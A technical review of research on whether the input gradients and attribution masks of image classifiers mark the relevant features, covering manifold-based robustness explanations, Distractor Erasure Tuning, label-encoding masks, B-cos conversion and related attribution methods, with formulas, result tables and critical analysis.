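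In two dimensions, the data for this proof lie on the outline of a square with rounded corners, and the label depends on whether a point is in the left or right half. The classifier with the widest margin uses only the horizontal coordinate, so its gradient is horizontal everywhere. This gradient is parallel to the top and bottom edges and perpendicular to the sides. It marks the coordinate that determines the label on all four edges, so in this example it is a good explanation even on the sides, where it is misaligned with the data.

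### Sensitivity along the manifold and away from it

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness objectives: gradient-norm regularization, training on noisy images, adversarial training, and a penalty on how much noise changes the output. They varied the strength of each objective and repeated the main experiments with 10 random seeds. They used an autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions to compute a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They added random perturbations of a fixed length, either inside the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and measured how far the network's output moved.

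Each objective produced the same pattern. With little or no regularization, the networks were accurate but more sensitive to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. As regularization increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily and dropped below on-manifold sensitivity, which stayed roughly constant. With still more regularization, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. Srinivas and colleagues call these three regimes weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness.

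The steep drop in accuracy matches their prediction that a network can gain off-manifold robustness, but not on-manifold robustness, with little loss of accuracy. They suggest that robustness benchmarks should distinguish the two, and that training should not make a network more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

The middle regime is less conclusive than its name implies, because the experiment uses on- and off-manifold perturbations of equal length and so does not measure the ratio in Definition 1. That definition projects a single noise vector, whose off-manifold part is much longer than its on-manifold part because most directions leave the manifold.

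For small perturbations, we can convert one measure into the other. Let $g_{\text{on}}$ and $g_{\text{off}}$ be the two parts of the gradient. A random perturbation of length $r$ changes the output by a mean square of $r^2\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2/k$ inside the tangent space and $r^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2/(d-k)$ outside it. If $s$ is the off-manifold output change divided by the on-manifold one (both root mean squares), then

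$$\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2} = \frac{(d-k)\,s^2}{(d-k)\,s^2 + k}$$

With $d = 3072$ and $k = 128$, equal sensitivity ($s = 1$) gives an off-manifold share of 96 percent, the same as for a random direction. Halving the off-manifold change reduces the share only to 85 percent. An even split requires the squared sensitivity to be 23 times smaller off the manifold than on it, so the off-manifold change must be about 4.8 times smaller than the on-manifold one. The same formula holds for a network with several outputs if the squared lengths are summed over the outputs.

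The gradient has therefore only just become better aligned with the manifold than a random vector when the off-manifold curve drops below the on-manifold curve. The trends are good evidence that robust training shifts gradients towards the manifold, but the gap between the curves would have to be nearly fivefold for the gradient to lie mostly on it. This conversion from gap to alignment is exact only for very small perturbations. It also depends on the choice of 128 dimensions for the manifold. With 20 dimensions, a gradient split evenly between on- and off-manifold directions would require a gap of about 12 times.

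The conversion also reveals a tension between the two studies. Srinivas and colleagues found that networks with little regularization were more sensitive off the manifold, which would put their gradients below the random baseline. But Bordt and colleagues found that the gradients of standard CIFAR-10 networks were above it, with a fraction of 0.27 in the user study against a baseline of about 0.2. The results may differ because Srinivas and colleagues used perturbations of finite size, while Bordt and colleagues measured the gradient itself. The networks also differed, and Bordt and colleagues trained theirs on rebuilt images.

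### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model

To measure perceptual alignment, Srinivas and colleagues would ideally have compared each gradient with that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Since nobody has that classifier for photographs, they used the score instead. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is its denoised version of $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, the score is

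$$\nabla_x \log p(x, \sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

The researchers compared the networks' input gradients with the score using LPIPS, a measure of how differently another network, AlexNet, responds to two images. Similarity to the score rose with regularization, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. On full-size ImageNet, where they used existing robust networks, similarity also rose with robustness. On ImageNet-64x64, a version with smaller images, they also trained excessively robust networks, and both accuracy and similarity fell. The gradients near the peak also looked the most like objects.

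These results support the link between off-manifold robustness and perceptual alignment, but regularization strength affects both, so their correlation does not show that one causes the other. Under excessive regularization, similarity fell even though off-manifold sensitivity was still falling. That fits the theory if on-manifold sensitivity fell faster, or if alignment also requires the network to be accurate. Penalising only the off-manifold part of the gradient would test the proposed cause more directly.

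Using the score as the target raises another problem, because a single score still contains the distractor. In Theorem 2, the distractor disappears because the scores of different classes are subtracted from one another. In a photograph of a dog on grass, the score describes how to make both the dog and the grass more realistic, so a gradient that matched it perfectly would also mark the background. LPIPS agrees well with people's judgements of how similar images are, but Srinivas and colleagues did not ask people to judge the gradients.

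They also took the gradients before the softmax, whereas Theorem 2 concerns probabilities. As the logit-shift example showed, adding the same function to every logit changes these gradients without changing the classifier. The problem is most serious in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, which used a diffusion model without class labels and summed the gradients of all the logits. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the sum of the logits can take any value while those differences stay fixed, so the main comparison measured a quantity that has no effect on the network's predictions. A supplementary comparison, which used the predicted class and a diffusion model with class labels, gave qualitatively the same result. This makes the finding more credible, although the same shift also changes the gradient of a single logit.

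### The letter A as a distractor

Photographs have no known distractor, so Srinivas and colleagues also built a dataset with one. Each image contains a handwritten digit and the letter "A", one above the other in random order. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and compared how much the output changed. The digit and the letter occupy blocks of the same size, so the comparison avoids the problem of unequal dimensions.

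The standard network was already more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. Adversarial training made this difference much larger, and the resulting network's gradients looked perceptually aligned. This agrees with Hypothesis 2, that robust models are off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold.

However, this test does not separate the signal manifold from the data manifold. The letter is always the same "A", so adding noise to it produces an image unlike any in the dataset, and a network that had only become flat away from the data manifold would also pass. A better test would use a distractor that varies, such as a random letter, and replace one letter with another instead of adding noise. The fixed "A" is also an easy case because it cannot act as a suppressor.

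### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz and colleagues reversed the experiment by training for aligned gradients and then measuring robustness. To the ordinary loss they added a penalty on the angle between each class's gradient and a target direction $g(x, y)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{y=1}^{C}\left(1 - \frac{\nabla f_y(x)^\top g(x,y)}{\|\nabla f_y(x)\|\,\|g(x,y)\|}\right)$$

The penalty ignores the gradient's length, and training used no adversarial images. Three of the targets were crude: the directions from the image to an arbitrary training image of the class, to the class's average image, and to the nearest image of the class. The fourth was a diffusion model's estimate of the score with the label, minus the score without it.

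This difference is another form of the gradient in Theorem 2, so Srinivas and colleagues would have done better to compare against it than against a single score, although it is harder to estimate. Ganz and colleagues found that at low noise the two scores are almost identical and their difference is perceptually meaningless, while at high noise the difference has little to do with the image, so they chose intermediate noise levels.

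The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to a total length ($L_2$ norm) of 0.5.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% |
| Towards one image | 79.46% | 46.63% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% |
| Towards the nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% |
| Difference of scores | 78.56% | 55.39% |
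| Adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% |

Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2 raised the score-trained network's accuracy under attack from 22.53 to 55.39 percent. These experiments show that changing the direction of the gradients can make a network robust, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But they test the off-manifold robustness explanation only indirectly. The researchers did not measure tangent spaces, and most of the gain came from using a target such as the direction from a frog to an arbitrary picture of a horse, where the straight line between the two passes through blends that are not realistic images.

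### Gradient penalties and image edges

Srinivas and colleagues illustrated their argument with gradient-norm regularization, and later work tested this penalty on a much larger scale. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, on ImageNet with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient at unaltered images. It reached 51.58 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 56.12 percent for state-of-the-art adversarial training, and needed about 60 percent as much computation. Earlier attempts had done much worse, which the researchers attributed largely to activation functions with sharp corners. Replacing these with smooth ones in a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy under attack from 6.82 to 30.00 percent.

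A penalty that applies equally in all directions and uses only real images can thus make a network robust on large photographs, as the explanation requires. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not compare sensitivity on and off the manifold, so their main result does not test that explanation.

Their experiments with image edges suggest another explanation for what people see in these gradients. Gradient size correlated with edge strength at about −0.45 in the standard network and about +0.56 in both robust networks (with both quantities on a logarithmic scale). The researchers then trained a network to align its class gradients with the edges, without penalising the size of the gradients, and its accuracy under attack reached 35.02 percent.

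The edge targets cover the whole image, including objects irrelevant to the label. According to Hypothesis 1, gradients that mark irrelevant objects should not look perceptually aligned. If people still find these edge-trained gradients meaningful, the hypothesis is too strict. The result also suggests that a robust gradient might resemble the score partly because both follow edges, so the diffusion-model comparison needs a control for this.

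### Images far from the data

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examines the inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence, and calls them the network's perceptual manifold. The researchers sampled these inputs by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until the network reached that confidence. On CIFAR-10, the inputs varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust ones. By the same measure, natural images of one class varied along about 10. Across 18 networks, higher accuracy under attack correlated with fewer dimensions.

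This experiment tests a different explanation, of why adversarial examples exist, but its results limit what we can expect from robust gradients. Most samples looked like noise. A few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, and these came from the classes with the fewest dimensions. A network with 43 percent accuracy under attack produced no recognisable samples.

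### Uses in image generation

Other researchers have built tools on perceptually aligned gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* describes a method that alters an image gradually until a standard classifier changes its label. To keep the changes realistic, it measures distance with the internal features of a robust ResNet-50. With a standard ResNet-50 instead, the transitions between images showed abrupt changes of class and fading. This supports using robust features, but the method relies on the explanation for their advantage without testing it.

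*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) used a robust classifier to improve a flow model, which turns noise into an image step by step. The classifier was trained to distinguish real images run backwards through the flow from samples on their way forwards. Its gradient then nudged new samples towards the path that leads to real images. On CIFAR-10, one correction improved the flow model's FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, from 4.34 to 3.57. A model that estimates the score directly did slightly better, at 3.45.

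Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable, and additional corrections did not help consistently. Like the ResNet-50 comparison, this shows that robust training made the gradients more useful. Bojan and colleagues did not measure whether the classifier was less sensitive to changes off the manifold, so they relied on this effect without testing its cause.

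## Can a trained model be adapted so that its attributions mark only relevant features?

Robust training only indirectly makes a classifier's gradients mark the relevant parts of an image. Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), developed by Bhalla and colleagues, searches for those parts directly. It tunes the classifier to be robust to erasure while looking for the smallest part of each image that must be kept. DiET then uses the resulting mask of kept and erased pixels as the explanation instead of improving the gradient.

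### Erasure and unfamiliar images

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cows from camels and relies only on the camel's hump and the sand. To check whether the sky matters, we could paint it grey and see if the output changes. But if no training image showed a camel under a flat grey sky, the output may change because the image is unfamiliar, even if the sky played no part in the original prediction.

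In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that such a change depends too much on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Their remedy, tested on text classifiers, is to also train on a copy of each text with 50 to 95 percent of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and reduced the accuracy lost to erasure by up to 22.9 points. Explanations often scored worse on the retrained classifiers, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores.

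Bhalla and colleagues build the method of erasure into their definition of an attribution. Let $m$ be a mask with a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to erase, and let $q$ be a replacement image drawn from a distribution $Q$ that is independent of the image and its label. The erased image is

$$x_s(m, q) = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot q$$

The $(\epsilon, Q)$-feature attribution is the sparsest mask that keeps the classifier's output probabilities nearly unchanged:

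$$\min_m \|m\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\,\|f(x_s(m,q)) - f(x)\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

If the classifier reacts to grey skies and $Q$ is plain grey, this mask has to include the sky. Searching for a better $Q$ is hard because $Q$ can be any distribution over whole images, and a fragile classifier may have no good $Q$. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fix $Q$ and change the classifier. They call a classifier $Q$-robust if no other distribution $Q'$ gives it sparser masks on average.

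Ordinary robust training limits the effect of small changes to every pixel, including those of the hump. A $Q$-robust classifier's output may change a lot when the hump changes, but should change little when the whole sky is replaced. Neither property implies the other. The standard networks on BlockMNIST almost always kept their predictions when the irrelevant pattern was removed, yet their gradients still marked it.

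### A stricter definition of the signal

In DiET's definition, the signal of an image is $x \odot m(x)$ and the distractor is $x \odot (1-m(x))$, where $m(x)$ is the sparsest mask that meets two conditions:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x \odot m(x)), \qquad p(y \mid x \odot (1-m(x))) = p(y)$$

Srinivas and colleagues required only the second condition, that the distractor alone carries no information about the label. The first condition adds that the distractor carries no further information about the label once the signal is known. Their Theorem 2 needs this conditional independence but does not assume it.

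The drawback is that suppressors, such as $x_2$ in the earlier two-pixel example, count as signal, so even a perfect mask would include them. It would also include spurious clues, such as the ground when camels usually stand on sand and cows on grass.

The second condition matters when the same information appears twice. In a picture of two identical cows, keeping only one might satisfy the first condition. But the other cow would then be in the distractor and still reveal the label, so the mask has to include both.

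### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues state that the attribution recovers the signal mask exactly if the classifier is Bayes-optimal and $Q$-robust and the signal is non-redundant. A signal is non-redundant when the first condition alone gives the right mask, which excludes the picture of two cows. Bayes optimality matters because a weaker classifier might ignore part of the signal.

The proof sets $\epsilon = 0$ and begins with an ideal $Q$ that draws real distractors from the data. It assumes that images with swapped distractors are realistic, so the Bayes-optimal classifier handles them correctly and the sparsest mask is the signal. For any other $Q$, such as plain grey, $Q$-robustness requires by definition that the masks be at least as sparse as those from the ideal $Q$, so they must be the same masks. The proof therefore assumes the difficult part, which is getting a classifier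 to treat grey like a real distractor such as sky.

The last step also has a gap, because "at least as sparse" allows masks that are too sparse. Suppose an image has two independent pixels, each $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and the label is "same" if they match and "different" otherwise. Neither pixel alone helps predict the label, so the signal consists of both pixels. Let $Q$ replace erased pixels with their mean, 0.

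A Bayes-optimal classifier must classify the four real images correctly but can give any output when a pixel is 0. One such classifier outputs "same" if only the second pixel is 0, and "different" for all other images containing a 0. Its output for a "different" image stays the same when both pixels are erased, and its output for a "same" image stays the same as long as the first pixel is kept. The masks therefore contain half a pixel on average. No other $Q'$ can do better, because an image with both pixels erased contains nothing of the original, so its output cannot match both labels. This classifier meets every assumption of the theorem, yet its masks never recover the signal.

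One way to repair the theorem is to assume that the classifier's output for an erased image is the true probability of each label given the visible pixels. In the example, the classifier would then have to give each label a probability of one half whenever a pixel is missing. The constraint on the mask becomes the same as the first condition, and the theorem's conclusion then follows from non-redundancy.

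### The algorithm

DiET has to find the masks and the robust classifier together. Let $f_b$ be the original classifier and $f_v$ the tuned one, which starts as a copy. Two losses, averaged over the images, guide the search:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \|m(x)\|_1 + \lambda_1\|f_v(x) - f_v(x_s)\|_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = \|f_v(x) - f_v(x_s)\|_1 + \lambda_2\|f_b(x) - f_v(x)\|_1$$

The first makes masks small while preserving the output. The second trains the classifier to give the same output for the full and the erased image, and to stay close to the original classifier. Neither uses labels. Both weights were 1 in the experiments.

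Each image has its own mask, which starts as all 1s. DiET first holds the classifier fixed and adjusts the masks by gradient descent, letting their values vary continuously, and then rounds the values to 0 or 1. Next it holds the masks fixed and adjusts the classifier. It repeats this cycle, making the masks sparser gradually because abrupt rounding makes the optimization unstable.

The masks are also coarser than the images, with each mask value covering a block of pixels. Coarser masks are easier to read, but blocks that are too large can hide informative pixels. A downscaling factor of 8 worked best. During training, Bhalla and colleagues filled each image's erased pixels with a single colour drawn from a normal distribution around the dataset's mean colour. Changing the spread of that distribution made little difference on the one dataset where they tried it.

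### Tests with a known answer

All the experiments used ResNet18 networks that were pre-trained on ImageNet and reached over 96 percent test accuracy on their new tasks. Hard MNIST places a large digit on a coloured background with smaller digits and patches of noise. For the chest X-rays, Bhalla and colleagues planted a small, barely perceptible noise patch in every image labelled "normal". When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 0, which shows that the classifier was relying on the patch.

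For each method, they then took as many of the highest-ranked pixels as there were pixels in the true mask, and divided the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. The last two columns of the table are for classifiers they deliberately trained to have misleading gradients, concentrated in the top left corner of the image.

| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-ray | Hard MNIST, misleading gradients | Chest X-ray, misleading gradients |
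|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 | 0.454 | 0.631 |
| B-cos network | 0.465 | did not converge | – | – |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 | 0.333 | 0.004 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 | 0.158 | 0.000 |
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

FullGrad combines the input gradient with gradients for the network's bias terms, and a B-cos network has layers designed to make its explanations readable. DiET was far ahead on the X-rays, where its overlap of 0.821 means that about 90 percent of its top-ranked pixels were correct. On Hard MNIST, its overlap of 0.461 means that only about 63 percent were correct, and the B-cos network did equally well.

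The X-ray result tests faithfulness more than it tests the theorem. The lungs also carry information about pneumonia, so the rest of the X-ray is not a distractor under DiET's definition. The planted patch is the correct region to highlight only because the classifier relied on it.

DiET also did best overall when the researchers erased the lowest-ranked pixels and measured accuracy. Part of this advantage arises because the tuned classifier tolerates erasure better. When they erased everything outside the true signal on Hard MNIST, the tuned classifier's output changed by 0.027, compared with 0.107 for the original. But DiET's maps also generally beat the gradient-based ones on the original classifier, which was not trained to tolerate erasure.

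The third dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of faces with dark, blonde or grey hair. Bhalla and colleagues chose the images so that glasses were correlated with dark hair. DiET marked the glasses in the dark-haired class and the hair in the other two. In the grey-haired class, it also marked wrinkles and bow ties, which the researchers had not known were clues.

CelebA has no true mask, so they tested what happened when they erased the important pixels instead of the unimportant ones:

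| Share of pixels erased | Least important first | Random | Most important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 77.2% |
| 40% | 96.7% | 93.5% | 56.9% |
| 60% | 96.7% | 82.6% | 39.2% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 58.7% | 33.9% |

They conclude that, for these models, the pixels outside the marked regions contain no information about the label. The numbers support only the narrower claim that the tuned classifier doesn't use those pixels. It learned to ignore them during tuning, whether or not they were informative.

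DiET needs access to the classifier's weights and to training images, though perhaps not many. On Hard MNIST, tuning a classifier on 1,500 unlabelled images instead of its 8,835 training images lowered accuracy from 97.7 to 96.2 percent with 90 percent of the pixels erased, and from 73.8 to 69.1 percent with 98 percent erased. The researchers did not test DiET on a task with hundreds of classes or on a larger architecture.

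### Does the mask explain the original classifier?

The mask describes the tuned classifier, while users usually want to understand the one they already have. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the two classifiers hardly differ. On full images, the classifiers' predictions agreed 99.6 percent of the time on Hard MNIST, 100 percent on the X-rays and 99.5 percent on CelebA. When the tuned classifier was given only the masked images, agreement was still at least 97.5 percent.

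However, two classifiers can give the same outputs for different reasons. If everyone with dark hair wore glasses and nobody else did, one classifier could use only hair and another only glasses, and they would agree on every image. DiET might even cause a classifier to switch from hair to glasses, because glasses cover fewer pixels and so allow a smaller mask. Comparing the original and tuned classifiers on images where the two features conflict would reveal the switch. Bhalla and colleagues swapped the X-ray patches to find out what the original classifier relied on, but did not report the same test for the tuned one.

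Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a network on partly erased images need not change it much. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers after deleting one random patch from half of the images. This changed a ResNet-50's probability for the correct class by 0.049 on average, while that network and a VGG-16 differed by 0.133. The Grad-CAM maps also stayed similar, and individual channels still responded to much the same images. But deleting one random patch is a much milder change than DiET's procedure, which can remove most of the image and doesn't select the parts at random.

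Hesse and colleagues tested attribution methods on the tuned networks by measuring how well the importance assigned to each patch predicted the drop in output when that patch was deleted. The best general-purpose method reached a rank correlation of only 0.25 on the ResNet-50, while BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, reached 0.797. DiET was not among the 23 methods they tested, and there appears to be no published independent test of it.

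### Masks that encode the label

A learned mask can also reveal the label by its shape. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with L2X, which trains one network to select pixels and another to classify the image from the selection. L2X reached 96.0 percent accuracy with a single pixel per handwritten digit. Since one pixel cannot show a digit, the two networks had learned together to use the pixel's position as a code for the label.

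To detect this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images with randomly hidden pixels. Because the hiding did not depend on the image, EVAL-X could not learn a code. It was right only 11.4 percent of the time when given L2X's selections, but 86.7 percent of the time when given those of REAL-X, the researchers' own method, which also trains its classifier with random hiding. Retraining a classifier on the masked images, as ROAR does, would miss the problem, because the new classifier could learn the code too.

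DiET can have the same problem, since it adjusts the masks and the classifier towards a shared goal. The two-pixel classifier above is an example. A code is less likely in practice because the classifier starts from a trained one and must keep matching it on full images, and because the masks are coarse and shrink gradually. Where the true masks are known, the overlap with them, especially on the X-rays, is evidence that any code played a limited role. This check isn't possible on CelebA, and Bhalla and colleagues report no test with EVAL-X.

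DiET uses learned masks rather than random ones because a classifier that must cope with every possible mask loses accuracy. In the Hard MNIST test, erasing the true distractor moved the output of a classifier trained with random erasure by 0.167, six times as much as it moved the output of the DiET classifier. But random erasure trains a classifier to give the true probabilities given the visible pixels, which the repaired theorem needs. Hase and colleagues point out that EVAL-X is a separate model, so it can show that a mask contains information about the label but not that the original classifier uses it.

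### Other ways to adapt or explain a model

Bhalla and colleagues counted it as an advantage over B-cos networks that DiET works on classifiers that already exist. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, largely removed that advantage by converting trained networks into B-cos networks. A B-cos layer replaces the linear operation $w^\top x$ with

$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\, \hat{w}^\top x$$

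where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. With $B = 2$, the output is large only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training aligns the weights with patterns in the images. The conversion sets $B = 2$, removes the bias terms and fine-tunes the network on its task.

Converting a ResNet-18 to a B-cos network raised its ImageNet accuracy from 69.6 to 71.5 percent. A score for how well the explanation picks out the right image in a grid of nine rose from 21.4 to 87.6. Conversion also took, on average, 5.2 times less training than building a B-cos network from scratch. However, a stronger ResNet-50 lost accuracy, falling from 80.9 to 77.3 percent. The tasks were much larger than DiET's, but the objection about explaining a different model applies here too, and more strongly because conversion changes the architecture.

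After conversion, the whole B-cos network computes $W(x)x$, and the matrix $W(x)$ serves as the explanation. $W(x)$ reproduces the output exactly, but other matrices can too. For example, the function $x_1x_2$ equals both $(x_2, 0)\cdot x$, which gives all the credit to pixel $x_1$, and $(0, x_1)\cdot x$, which gives it all to $x_2$. The network's architecture determines which matrix we get.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) computes attributions for vision transformers without changing the model. These networks divide an image into patches and use attention weights to set how much each patch affects the others. Since the attention weights depend on the image, the gradient of a layer $L(x)x$ has two parts, the transformation $L(x)$ and a term for how that transformation changes with the image. DAVE discards the second term as unstable. It then averages the first over slightly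 rotated and noisy copies of the image and multiplies the result by the pixel values.

On DeiT-III, a widely used vision transformer, DAVE scored 65.76 percent on a grid test like the one above, against 53.84 for the best competitor. On another transformer, its lead was under two points. Such tests give higher scores to maps that fall on the labelled object, so a faithful map of a network that relies on the background can score poorly. Because DAVE discards the second term, it also leaves out the influence a patch can have by redirecting attention to other patches.

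Another option is to mark in advance the regions the network should ignore. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a training method that reduces the fragility of input gradients in masked regions relative to the rest of the image. Its strongest version reduced this ratio from 1.497 to 0.024 on MNIST with planted decoys. On a dataset of plant photographs, the same version did no better than ordinary training (0.914 against 0.909).

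*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also uses learned masks, but applies them to a language model's internal components, such as its attention heads, instead of its inputs. It learns a ranking of these components while the model stays frozen. At each training step, it draws a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-ranked components active and sets the others to the values they take on a contrasting input. The same ranking is typically used for a whole task, so it cannot encode the answer to each example the way L2X's selections did.

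The method leads a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures the gap between the model's outputs for the right and wrong answers when only the top-ranked components are active, scaled so that the full model scores 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components exaggerate this gap, a flaw in the measure that Arora and colleagues acknowledge. DiET rules out such exaggeration by requiring the output to stay the same.
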